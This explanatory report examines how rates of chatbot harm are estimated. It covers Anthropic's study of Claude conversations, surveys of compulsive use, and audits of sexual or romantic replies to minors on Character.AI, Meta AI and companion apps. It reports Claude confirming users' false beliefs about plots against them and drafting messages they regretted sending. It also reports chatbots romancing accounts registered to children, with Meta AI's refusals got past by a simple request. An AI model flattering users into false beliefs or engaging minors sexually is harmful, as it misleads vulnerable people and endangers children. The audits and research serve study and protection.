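About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. About 40% of all conversations involved programming, which lowered the overall rate. A chatbot that people used mainly to discuss their relationships could have a much higher overall rate than Claude, even if it gave the same replies.

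In most cases of reality distortion, users sought confirmation of something they already believed, Claude gave it, and they built on that belief. Some described elaborate plots against them, and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED". In the most common form of action distortion, Claude wrote complete messages to partners or relatives, which users appeared to send unchanged.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the distortion had really happened. They found evidence that a user had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of the 1.5 million conversations (about 720), and that a user had acted inconsistently with their own values in 0.018% (about 270). Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Others regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted, and a typical comment was "it wasn't me". The researchers consider these rates a lower bound, because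 users who regret following Claude's advice may not return to say so.

That would be true if the classifier made no false alarms. Sharma and colleagues' margin of error for false beliefs, 0.045% to 0.052%, accounts for chance in which conversations were sampled but not for classifier mistakes. When the researchers checked Opus against human graders, more than 95% of its ratings were within one step of the human rating. That standard is lenient on a four-step scale, because a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one step of every human rating except "severe". The initial screening also wrongly removed about one in ten of the conversations it should have kept. The researchers describe their results as a broad picture rather than a precise measurement.

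The researchers tracked changes over time in more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. New Claude models came out at about that time, but the increase was gradual, and the researchers could not identify its cause. People may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, for example, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

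Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, but above average when there were signs that they had adopted false beliefs. Training a chatbot to maximise users' approval could therefore encourage some of the replies that mislead people most. Anthropic tested one of its preference models, which score possible replies during training, on 360 artificial conversations designed to invite such replies. When it chose the replies that the model scored highest, misleading ones were neither much more nor much less common.

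### What outsiders can check

Sharma and colleagues published their definitions and their classifier's instructions, so another company could use the same method on its own product. Outsiders still can't rerun the study on Claude's conversations, which Anthropic holds. They know even less about OpenAI's estimates. To check those, they would need the classifier's error rates, the original rate of poor replies and the number of people who show signs of distress in more than one week. Human checking inside OpenAI may also be limited. The few people who review disturbing ChatGPT messages have more than they can handle, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*.

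OpenAI has said it will start publishing new evaluations for users under 18, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. Meta has released a figure on sexual replies to minors. But so far, companies have mostly decided for themselves what to publish and when. In August 2026, JCOTS found that commercial chatbots lacked independent, verifiable safety testing and incident reporting, even though 16 states had passed chatbot laws that year.

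The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has demanded some of the missing information. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they measure, test and monitor harm to children and teenagers from chatbots that act as companions. The companies' answers go only to the FTC, which can publish its findings, but the orders set no date for publication. Several states have also subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation into its users' safety, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026).

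California's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026 and will produce the first regular public figures on crisis referrals. Operators must already publish how they respond when users express suicidal thoughts. From July 1, 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. The office must post the data online.

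These counts will be hard to interpret because the law, as enacted, does not require companies to report how many users they have, how many different people received a referral, or how often a chatbot failed to detect that someone was in danger. A company whose chatbot missed most signs of distress would report fewer referrals than a more careful competitor, and so might look safer.

New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies that operate companion chatbots to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. It does not require companies to publish how often they detect suicidal thoughts or make referrals.

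## How common is compulsive use?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how many people use chatbots compulsively. Published rates run from a few percent to about a third of those surveyed. Many of the higher rates come from questionnaires that don't separate relying on a useful tool from losing control over how much one uses it. Among American children who use AI, 4% say that a month without it would be very hard.

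### What would count

The closest official model is gaming disorder, which the World Health Organization included in ICD-11, the current edition of its classification of diseases. The diagnosis requires that a person has impaired control over gaming, gives it increasing priority over other interests and daily activities, and keeps playing, or plays more, despite harm. The pattern must also seriously impair family life, work, education or another important area, and normally lasts at least 12 months.

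Vasiliu (2026) points out in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* that neither ICD-11 nor DSM-5-TR, the American psychiatric manual, recognises any disorder of chatbot use. ICD-11 names only gambling and gaming as addictive behaviours, but it also has a category for "other specified" ones. *The Problematic Behaviour Scale (PBS-5)*, a Swiss paper on screening for such behaviours, suggests that several other online habits could go in that category. A psychiatrist could in principle put chatbot use there too, but there are no agreed criteria for it.

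Vasiliu offers four provisional signs: failed attempts to cut down, damage to work, study or social life, use of the chatbot to manage mood or distress, and continued use despite knowing the consequences. The third sign is not a criterion for gaming disorder, and it would apply to many of the young people who ask a chatbot for advice when they feel sad or nervous, including those who do so twice a year.

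One case Vasiliu describes does resemble a disorder. A 50-year-old man with a history of depression created five virtual lovers in ChatGPT, all based on the same idol, and spent about two hours a day with them. His sleep and work suffered, and he could not stop thinking about the idol. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced the five with two sisterly characters and ruled out romantic themes, and he improved over the next ten days. Two hours is less than many people spend watching television, so a measure based on time alone would probably not have identified his use as compulsive.

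### How a questionnaire produces a rate

Researchers usually measure compulsive use by asking people how far they agree with a list of statements, or how often each applies to them. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) used three statements, about opening a chatbot without intending to, putting off necessary tasks because of it, and losing sleep because of it. These correspond roughly to the three criteria for gaming disorder. Two personality studies, *Moral Disengagement and Unethical Generative AI Use as the Chain Mediators* and *Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative artificial intelligence use*, used a six-item scale with statements such as "I felt an urge to use GAI more and more" and "I tried to cut down on the use of GAI without success" (GAI is generative AI).

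Researchers average the answers on the six-item scale, which run from 1 to 5, so very different patterns of answers can produce the same score. A person who answers 5 to three statements and 1 to the other three, including the one about failing to cut down, scores 3, the same as a person who answers 3 to everything. A clinician would look at the pattern, because a diagnosis of gaming disorder requires all the criteria and a high score on one cannot make up for the absence of another.

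An average score also doesn't show what share of people have a problem. To estimate that, researchers must choose a cut-off, a score above which they count someone as a case. They can check a cut-off for gaming disorder against clinicians' diagnoses, but there are no such diagnoses for chatbot use, so they have to choose the cut-off another way.

*Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China* (2026) surveyed 241 students using a questionnaire scored from 16 to 80, and set the cut-off for being "at risk" at 40, barely above the average score of 38. To support that choice, the researchers used a statistical method that sorted the scores into two clusters, centred on about 32 and 53, with a midpoint of 42. But this method produces as many clusters as the researcher requests, even if the students differ only by degree. The published averages imply that about 30% of the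 students fell into the higher cluster, and a cut-off of 40 would flag at least as many. The calculation does not show that any of them had lost control of their use.

German figures on social media, which is better studied than chatbot use, show how much the measured rate depends on the threshold. In a 2025 survey of 10- to 17-year-olds, 6.6% met the standard for pathological use and another 21.5% for risky use, according to osna.fm's *Study Shows AI Chatbots Heighten Risky Media Consumption*. The rate of problematic use is therefore about 7%, or 28% if risky use is counted. For smartphones, Sándor, Pirwani and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessment of the SABAS cutoff point* that some researchers propose a threshold of 23 points out of 36 on one common scale, while others use none.

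The German study covered chatbots for the first time in that round. DAK-Gesundheit (2026), the health insurer that ran the study with Hamburg's university hospital, reported that almost 8% of minors use chatbots to relieve loneliness, as do more than 30% of adolescents with depressive symptoms. These figures don't measure compulsive use, since someone can use a chatbot for comfort without losing control.

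### What the scales have found

Two other recently tested scales do not give a rate as easily. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, built a 20-item questionnaire from interviews and earlier addiction scales, then tested it on two groups of Chinese college students (547 and 687 people), recruited for convenience rather than at random. The items cover lack of control, withdrawal symptoms, effects on mood, and negative impacts. The researchers call the students' overall level of dependence "relatively high", which describes their scores rather than how many had a problem. The mood items also cover whether chatbots improve the user's feelings, so a student who feels better after a conversation scores as more dependent.

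The other scale has eight items, including ones on excessive trust in a chatbot's answers and difficulty functioning without the chatbot. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* (2026) states that the scale has no clinical cut-off, so researchers treat the score as a matter of degree.

Vasiliu cites Huang and colleagues, who classed 17% of about 5,000 Chinese adolescents as dependent on AI, and 24% a semester later. The second survey covered only about 3,800 adolescents, so some of the increase may reflect who stayed in the study. In another study that Vasiliu cites, 32.7% of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe showed "addictive patterns". In Zhang and colleagues' survey of 1,004 Chinese university students, which *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarises, 8.3% reported heavy dependence, meaning a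 score of 8 to 10. Only 45.8% of the students used chatbots, so if the 8.3% is a share of all students, heavy dependence affected about 18% of users.

These numbers are weak evidence about the general public. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use. Of these, 20 had recruited college or university students, and 17 came from China. Almost all were surveys, and most questioned people only once. Eight did not define what they were studying.

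Dagnino and colleagues also compared what the studies were meant to measure with the statements in their questionnaires. One scale for "AI dependence" combined "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" with "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information". The first statement concerns control, the second concerns attachment, and the third may only mean that the respondent finds ChatGPT useful, but agreeing with any of them raises the same score. Other researchers had adapted scales for social media, smartphones and computers, and one study borrowed seven items from a fast-food addiction scale.

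The ACSID-11 is a questionnaire closer to the medical criteria. It follows the ICD-11 and was designed for use with different online activities. *Validation of the english assessment of criteria for specific internet-use disorders (ACSID-11)* tested it on 1,823 users of Tinder and online pornography. A version for chatbots, given to a random sample of the public, would produce a much more useful estimate than any of the student surveys.

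### A month without AI

The best American sample comes from a March 2026 survey by Common Sense Media, which asked 1,032 AI users aged 9 to 17 how hard it would be to stop using AI for a month. One in five said it would be hard, including 4% who said "very hard". Among daily users, 42% said it would be hard and 11% very hard. Zimmermann, writing for the organisation in *New youth research identifies signs of AI dependency*, presented these answers as signs of dependency but noted that 80% of the children surveyed would not find stopping hard.

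The question measures how much children would miss AI, which they might do for different reasons. A 16-year-old who plans every essay with ChatGPT might expect homework to be miserable for a month without it, even if they have never struggled to close the app. The survey also counted search summaries, writing assistants and school tutoring programs as AI. Even among children who used AI weekly rather than daily, 18% said that stopping would be hard, though few compulsive users would go most of the week without it.

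Homework probably explains part of the result. Of the children who used AI for schoolwork, 16% agreed that they found it difficult to start or complete homework without it, as did 28% of those who used it for schoolwork every day. That may be a serious problem for their education, but teaching a child to write unaided would be a more sensible response than treating an addiction.

Common Sense Media combined the answers on homework and on stopping for a month with a third item, whether children sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do (11% agreed). The total depends heavily on how many of the three a child must endorse:

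| Signs required | Share of young AI users |
|---|---|
| At least one of three | 29% |
| At least two | 12% |
| All three | 4% |

The three items don't cover whether a child has tried to cut down and failed, neglected other activities, or carried on despite harm, so even the 4% at the bottom of the table is not an estimate of compulsive use. It could be too high, because a child can agree with all three statements and still be able to stop at will. It could also miss a child who role-plays with a companion chatbot until 3 a.m. every night but does homework unaided.

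In the organisation's earlier research on phones and other technology, from 2023, over two-thirds of 11- to 17-year-olds said they had difficulty stopping once they had started using technology, or used it to escape negative feelings. Almost one in five (18%) often felt restless, frustrated or irritated when they could not get online or check their phone. The two-thirds figure is high partly because it counts anyone who gave either answer, and wanting to escape a bad mood is common. The 18% figure is more informative because it measures a feeling children often had, whereas the AI question asked about a hypothetical month. The questions are worded too differently to rank AI against phones, but nothing in the answers suggests that AI has a stronger hold on children than phones do.

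### What users describe

In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) used language models to sort posts from two Reddit communities, one about chatbot addiction and one about the dangers of AI. Some users who believed they had a problem wrote of deleting their apps, relapsing and trying again. One had exchanged almost 13,000 messages with a single chatbot and thought that talking to the same character each time had deepened the attachment. Others felt manipulated or bereaved when an update changed how their companion behaved. One person who had quit was rebuilding a routine around exercise and seeing people.

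Of the posts Zhu and colleagues analyzed, 38.6% fell under difficulties with self-regulation, a category that also includes advice on coping and complaints about harmful replies. Posts mainly about addiction, dependency or the displacement of relationships made up 14.9%. The writers had chosen to come forward, and adding more posts from the forum about AI's dangers would have lowered the 38.6% figure. Zhu and colleagues also describe a collection of 2,428 posts, but their percentages add up only if the total is 1,185.

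People also use chatbots compulsively for different reasons. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), a study of 14 Reddit communities, distinguishes escapist role-play, attachment to a companion, and "epistemic rabbit holes", in which users are drawn in by the pursuit of knowledge. A questionnaire about loneliness and affection would probably miss many people in the last group.

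Young adults who call themselves dependent on chatbots often mean that they rely on them for many tasks. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) questioned 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used general-purpose chatbots at least weekly. The researchers recruited them through a paid research site and a newsletter for Microsoft interns, so the group does not represent all young adults. Seventy-four of them, about a quarter, agreed that they were dependent. They described dependence as turning to a chatbot constantly and for everything, using it to save effort, and handing over tasks such as learning, making decisions or sorting out feelings. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship.

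Milton and colleagues then asked everyone how much they agreed with statements from existing dependence scales, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). The table gives the median answer in each group.

| Statement, in brief | Called themselves dependent | Others | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I become fully absorbed when using a chatbot | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| I rely too much on chatbots | 2 | 1 | Yes |
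| I feel uneasy or upset when I cannot use one | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| I often open one without intending to | 2 | 1 | No |
| I find my use difficult to control | 1 | 1 | No |
| I have tried to cut down and failed | 1 | 1 | No |
| I lose sleep because of chatbots | 1 | 1 | No |
| Chatbots have damaged my relationships | 1 | 1 | No |

The statements that did not distinguish the groups were those closest to the criteria for gaming disorder. At least half of the people who considered themselves dependent strongly disagreed that their use was hard to control. But the researchers set a demanding standard by counting only large differences between the groups. People who felt more dependent were also somewhat more likely to report trouble controlling their use.

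Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales are a poor match for dependence as users experience it. The scales could also have been accurate, with most of the group having no compulsion. If so, about a quarter of these young adults relied on chatbots more than they liked, and far fewer had lost control.

Their worries were still serious. A programmer felt their coding skills declining, and others doubted they could tackle a new problem alone. One student said they turned to a chatbot too quickly, despite knowing it would be better to work unaided, which comes close to continuing despite harm. The dependent group also used chatbots more often than the others (several times a day, compared with several times a week), but not for longer at a time. Some American states require companion chatbots to show a warning after three hours of use, so a person who uses one for two minutes, forty times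 a day, might never see it.

### Is "addiction" the right word?

Researchers who call compulsive chatbot use an addiction point to preoccupation, a need for more, distress when access ends, and failed attempts to stop. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, argue that heavy chatbot use can fit the definition of behavioural addiction, in which an activity takes the place of a drug. There was a similar debate about gambling and gaming before they entered the diagnostic manuals. Vasiliu adds that some Replika users reacted with grief and anger, much like withdrawal, when the company removed a feature they were attached to.

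In a 2025 paper titled *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux argued against the idea of ChatGPT addiction. According to Vasiliu, they see the idea as part of a recurring moral panic about new technology, and find no convincing evidence that users suffer impaired control, distress or damage to their daily lives. Their objection is strongest when applied to the questionnaires. If researchers replace "smartphone" with "chatbot" in a smartphone addiction scale, some respondents will inevitably score high, whether or not chatbot addiction exists. Vasiliu, who takes a middle position, warns of the same circularity. Labelling heavy but useful activity an addiction could also lead people to treat it as an illness. Milton and colleagues reminded their participants that people "depend" on glasses to see.

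Some of the people who posted on Reddit had tried repeatedly to stop and failed, which suggests that some users do lose control. But the posts don't show how common this is. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of emotional reliance doesn't show this either, because attachment is different from loss of control. Readers can disagree about who is addicted even when they have detailed accounts. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), coders classified 185 reports of harm and agreed 83.8% of the time on whether addiction was present. That is a score of only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

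Much of the dispute is about whether compulsive use causes distress or results from it. Vasiliu cites a study of 2,602 ChatGPT users in Vietnam in which compulsive users had more anxiety, burnout and disturbed sleep, but it is unclear which came first. Huang and colleagues surveyed their Chinese adolescents twice and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, while dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. This suggests that many heavy users are trying to cope with an existing problem, although a single semester may be too short for some harms to appear. If distress usually comes first, limiting a depressed teenager's access to a chatbot without treating the depression would remove a way of coping and leave the underlying problem.

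## How often do minors meet sexual or romantic content?

In 2025, about 8% of American teenagers said they used AI companions for romantic or flirtatious exchanges. There is less survey data on explicitly sexual exchanges. That year, adults posing as children got sexual replies from both Character.AI's and Meta's chatbots, but Meta said sexual content made up 0.02% of its chatbots' replies to minors.

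### What children report

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), the March survey of 9- to 17-year-olds, asked children whether a chatbot had ever said or shown them something they felt "wasn't okay or wasn't meant for someone your age". Of the 823 who had used chatbots, 17% said this had happened (9% once and 8% more than once), and another 6% preferred not to answer. About two-thirds of all the children surveyed had used a chatbot, so roughly 11% of the full sample reported such an experience.

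The share of children who have encountered sexual content could be higher or lower than 17%, because the question wasn't specific to sexual content. A child who had read a gory story or a racist joke could reasonably have said yes. But a 14-year-old who enjoyed a romantic role-play might have seen nothing wrong with it and said no.

Of the children with such an experience, 33% had told a trusted adult about the latest one, 53% had not and 14% declined to say. These percentages are approximate because they come from about 140 children. Some may have stayed silent out of embarrassment. Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), an annual survey of 1,000 young people by a child-protection charity, found that preteens had become less likely to tell anyone after a sexual experience online, often because they feared shame and judgement. That finding covers all online sexual experiences,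 most of which probably involve other people rather than chatbots.

Adults who discover a chatbot's sexual messages to a child may not take them seriously. MindSite News' *A Pediatrician's Warning* (2026) describes parents who found graphic messages on their daughter's school laptop and concluded that a paedophile was grooming her. When they took the laptop to the school, the principal told them not to worry because the messages came from a chatbot.

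Hinduja and Patchin's survey of 3,466 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 produced a much higher figure. *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that 47.1% of those who had used conversational chatbots had experienced at least one form of harm. *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* (Florida Atlantic University) reports that 60.2% of the teenagers had used one, so the 47.1% is about 28% of everyone surveyed.

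Hinduja and Patchin asked about 13 kinds of harmful interaction, and people recall more incidents from a list like that than from a single general question. They also counted experiences that many children would not describe as unsuitable for their age. The most common was a request for personal information that made the teenager uncomfortable (32.3% of users), followed by feeling manipulated or pressured (23.1%). Gallagher gives no separate figure for sexual content.

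The most direct survey evidence comes from Common Sense Media's 2025 study of AI companions, which found that 72% of teenagers had used one. CSBA reports that 8% used companions for romantic or flirtatious interactions. Robb says in *Dr Michael Robb AI Companions Presentation* that this is 8% of all 1,060 teenagers surveyed, including those who had never used a companion. Among those who had, the rate would be about 11%.

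Even this figure is only a rough guide to how many teenagers encounter sexual content. Flirting with a fictional character may never become sexual, and a teenager whose role-play did might have chosen "role-playing or imaginative scenarios" from the list of uses instead. The question also asked what teenagers used companions for, so it would miss a child whose adventure story unexpectedly turned sexual. About a third of companion users said a companion had said or done something that made them uncomfortable, but that could be anything from a sexual advance to an insult.

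### What children type

Children may be reluctant to admit in a survey that they have had sexual conversations with chatbots, especially if the survey reaches them through their parents. Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* by analysing what 3,363 American minors typed into 88 chatbot apps between January and September 2025. The data came from Aura, a company that sells parents an app for monitoring their children's devices. Some of the researchers work for Aura, which profits if parents worry about chatbots.

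Maheux and colleagues grouped the text into "user-app-days", each containing everything one child typed into one app on one day. A language model then labelled the themes in each user-app-day, which could have several. Sexual role-play appeared in 15% of the 42,355 user-app-days and romantic role-play in 8%, while 62% involved using the chatbot as a tool, such as for homework or image-making. Sexual role-play had to be explicitly sexual and continue for at least two turns. Other requests for sexual material or information had a separate label, so a question about contraception would not have counted as sexual role-play.

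The 15% is a share of days, and the share of children could be much smaller. Suppose 95 out of 100 children use a chatbot for homework on ten days each, and the other five use one for sexual role-play on 34 days each. Sexual role-play would then take up 15% of the days but involve only 5% of the children. Use in the Aura sample was similarly uneven. Half the children had four app-days or fewer, but the average was nearly 13 because a minority used chatbots very often.

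The children were also unusual in that their parents had installed monitoring software and turned on an optional keyboard that recorded typing. Some parents may have done so because they were already worried, which would raise the rate. Some children may have moved their most private conversations to an unmonitored device, which would lower it. The study also left out chatbots inside Instagram and Snapchat, because chatting with AI is not the main purpose of those apps.

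The data also had errors. Aura's records listed eight users as one year old, so some parents had entered the wrong birth date or shared the device with their children. The language model's labels matched human coders' labels fairly well, scoring 0.81 out of 1, but some days will have the wrong label.

Despite these problems, the study is good evidence that sexual role-play is a regular activity for some minors. It was relatively more common among the younger users, and children typed more on days with sexual role-play than on days with most other kinds of chatbot use. Romantic and sexual role-play was far rarer in Anthropic's study of Claude, but many of the apps in the Aura data are made for it. The keyboard did not record the chatbots' replies, so Maheux and colleagues could not tell how often the child, rather than the chatbot, began the sexual part of a conversation.

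### Fifty hours on Character.AI

Audits can show how chatbots reply to accounts registered to minors. In 2025, the campaign groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative tested Character.AI, where users create characters and publish them for others to chat with. Adult researchers invented five child personas aged 12 to 15 and opened an account for each, according to ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*. They registered each account with the persona's age, except that the 12-year-old had to be registered as 13, the minimum age.

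For each child, the researchers chose ten characters that suited the child's interests and had at least 5,000 previous interactions with users. They chatted with each character for 15 minutes and mentioned the child's age in the first five minutes. They dropped 24 characters whose replies were perfunctory or repetitive, and held further conversations of 30 to 60 minutes with the other 26.

In about 50 hours of conversation, the researchers counted 669 harmful replies. They classed 296 as grooming or sexual exploitation, 173 as emotional manipulation, 98 as violence or physical danger, 58 as risks to mental health, and 44 as racism or hate speech.

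The grooming category covers simulated sexual acts and encouragement to hide a relationship from parents, but also flirting, excessive praise, offers of gifts and cuddling. Many of the 296 replies were therefore not sexual, although some of the published conversations are hard to defend. In one, a character described as a 34-year-old art teacher expressed romantic feelings for his 12-year-old student. In another, a 21-year-old character told a 12-year-old that their age difference did not matter. Character.AI's filters blocked several of the most explicit messages, but the romantic conversations continued.

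The results work out at about 13 harmful replies an hour, including six in the grooming category. A child might meet this material at a similar rate if they chose similar characters and responded as the researchers did. The researchers could also repeat the same conversations after Character.AI changed its filters to see whether the rate fell.

The rate can't show what share of children on Character.AI meet sexual content. The 24 characters the researchers dropped accounted for only six of the 50 hours, so most of the testing was with the characters best at keeping a conversation going. Harmful replies also tend to cluster. One romance could produce dozens, while a character that helps with essays might produce none in an hour. The researchers' typing speed affects the rate too, since a faster typist gets more replies.

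The researchers' own behaviour may also have affected the results. They raised sensitive topics in some conversations, and the 12-year-old persona was curious about romance and told the art teacher that she shared his feelings. A child who changed the subject might have had a different experience. But curiosity about romance is ordinary at that age, and the Aura data show that some real children do pursue these conversations. The test is therefore a reasonable guide to what a curious child could have encountered on Character.AI in 2025, but it doesn't show how many did.

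ParentsTogether Action's report contains no reply from Character.AI, but the company described its protections for minors at about the same time to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. According to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, Character.AI said that users under 18 had a separate model with extra safeguards, stricter filters, a narrower choice of characters, and a notification after an hour of use. This account is compatible with the test results, because a filter set to catch explicit language can block a sex scene and still let an adult character declare love to a child.

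### Meta's chatbots and the 0.02%

From January 2025, Wall Street Journal reporters held hundreds of test conversations with Meta AI, the assistant built into Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp, and with characters that users had created on the same platforms. Their article, *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users—Even Children* (2025), reports that Meta AI took part in sexual role-play with Instagram accounts registered to 13-year-olds, even when the tester began by giving an age and school grade. Meta AI often refused at first or suggested something innocent, but the reporters could regularly get past this with a simple request.

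Meta called the testing manipulative and unrepresentative, and a spokesman said this way of using the product was so "manufactured" that it was hypothetical. According to EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find*, the company also said that sexual content made up 0.02% of AI replies to users under 18 over 30 days.

Both findings can be true because the newspaper tested what happens when a teenager pursues a romantic conversation, while Meta counted all its chatbots' replies to teenagers, including those about homework and football. If one reply in 1,000 came from a romantic role-play, and a fifth of the replies in those role-plays were sexual, sexual content would make up 0.02% of all replies. A teenager who began a romantic role-play would still be very likely to receive sexual replies.

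A rate of 0.02% is one reply in 5,000, which could still add up to a great many. Suppose that a million teenagers each received 20 replies a day, or 600 over 30 days. Together they would receive 120,000 sexual replies. The number of teenagers affected would depend on how concentrated those replies were:

| How the sexual replies are distributed | Teenagers who receive any in 30 days | Share of the million |
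|---|---|---|
| At random among all replies | About 113,000 | 11.3% |
| In runs of 20, one run per teenager affected | 6,000 | 0.6% |
| In runs of 100, one run per teenager affected | 1,200 | 0.12% |

The lower rows are more realistic, because a chatbot's replies depend on the conversation so far and role-play tends to continue once it starts. The teenagers in those rows would have much more intense exposure than the average suggests. Replacing the invented numbers would require Meta to release the share of teenage users who received at least one sexual reply, its definition of sexual content and its classifier's error rates. The 0.02% also can't include teenagers who had registered as adults, unless Meta could identify them some other way.

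The Wall Street Journal reported that a Meta employee had warned colleagues in an internal note that Meta AI would produce inappropriate content "within a few prompts", even for a user who claimed to be 13. This casts doubt on the part of Meta's defence in which its spokesman spoke of people who spend "hours manipulating our products". People familiar with the products also told the newspaper that companionship, often with romantic overtones, was the main use of Meta's AI characters. That applied to users of all ages, so it doesn't show how many teenagers used them this way.

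Some of the behaviour resulted from company policy. People familiar with the decision told the newspaper that Meta had exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content after its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that the chatbot team was too cautious. Staff had warned that this would give minors access to sexual role-play. In late 2024, after lobbying from staff, Zuckerberg agreed to bar teenagers' accounts from user-created characters, but Meta AI remained available to everyone aged 13 and over. Meta denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards.

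In August 2025, Reuters reported on Meta's rules for its chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages that the company's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which reproduces the article, quotes a passage allowing a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The rules forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They told staff and contractors what to treat as acceptable when building and training the products, so a chatbot could send a child a romantic reply without breaking the rules.

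Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages were erroneous and conflicted with Meta's policies, which he said prohibited sexualised role-play between adults and minors. He also acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta declined to release the revised document.

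The rules also make the 0.02% figure harder to interpret. Meta gave it in the spring, months before removing the passages. If Meta counted sexual replies by similar standards, it would have left out romantic conversations with children that many parents would find alarming.

After the Wall Street Journal presented its findings to Meta, the company gave accounts registered to teenagers a separate version of Meta AI that would not generate content that went further than kissing. It also restricted explicit conversations in the voices of celebrities. But shortly before publication, the reporters found that Meta AI still often allowed romantic scenarios with users who said they were underage. Later in 2025, Meta said it would let parents block their teenagers from chatting with AI characters on Instagram starting in 2026, according to The Atlanta Voice.

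### Four companion services in Australia

Regulators can demand information that journalists and campaigners can't get. In October 2025, eSafety required Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi to explain how they had protected children between July and September. It published the results in March 2026, concluding that none of the four had "any meaningful age checks" during those three months. They relied on the age users gave at sign-up, app store age ratings, or both.

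All four companies told eSafety they considered unrestricted access to pornography, including sexualised chats, harmful to children. But Chai and Chub AI let users switch adult material on and off. Chai took no action even when it found a user was below its minimum age, while the other three said they suspended or banned such accounts. Chub AI reported that it had blocked explicit characters for all Australian users from July 2025, but for some searches it displayed a message suggesting a way around the restriction.

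| Service | Trust and safety staff, September 2025 | Confirmed user reports about pornography, July–September 2025 | Later change in Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 37 | 3,164 | Introduced age checks and ended chat for minors |
| Chai | 6.5 | 504 | Limited chat to paying subscribers |
| Chub AI | 0 | No figure; its terms did not mention pornography | Withdrew its service |
| Nomi | 0 | 0 | Promised further age checks |

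The reports came from users worldwide, and their number is a poor measure of how much pornography each service produced. Nomi may have received none because its users wanted sexual content or saw no point in complaining. ParentsTogether Action puts Character.AI's audience at more than 28 million people a month, so the company confirmed about one report for every 9,000 monthly users over the quarter. That rate is far below the 17% of young American chatbot users who said they had come across something unsuitable. The groups and products differ, but most children who see such content probably never file a report.

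The findings describe safeguards, not what children experienced. eSafety relied on the companies' own answers and did not assess how well their filters worked. The companies may not know either. Chub AI said it had no error rates for any of its safety tools, and Nomi had stopped recording the error rates it once had.

eSafety's survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17 gives a better idea of how many children might be at risk. While 79% had used an AI assistant or companion, only 8% had ever used a companion, including 5% who had used Character.AI. Two percent had used a companion app intended for adults, which would be about 50,000 children nationally. Unlike the American figure of 72%, the 8% excludes assistants such as ChatGPT, so it does not cover everyone who could meet romantic content.

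Under Australian codes that took effect in March 2026, companies that offer companion chatbots must either prevent them from generating sexually explicit material or use appropriate age checks, not just self-declared ages, to keep children away from it. A company that disobeys a direction to comply may face a penalty of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars.

### Can age checks keep children out?

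Character.AI made the most drastic change. After several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, it announced on October 29, 2025, that users under 18 would lose access to open-ended chat by November 25, Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune. Until then, minors could chat for up to two hours a day, with the limit falling over time, according to Windows Report's *Character.AI to End Open-Ended Chats for Teen Users by November 25*. They could still use the characters to make videos, stories and streams.

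The ban depends on knowing who is under 18. Character.AI said it would combine its own age-assessment model with outside services such as Persona, which verifies people's identities. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child safety advocates praised the ban but that the announcement raised questions about how the checks would work. The checks may have started later in Australia. An eSafety guide dates the end of chat for minors to November 25, but the regulator's March findings date both the removal of chat for Australian minors and the new age checks to early 2026.

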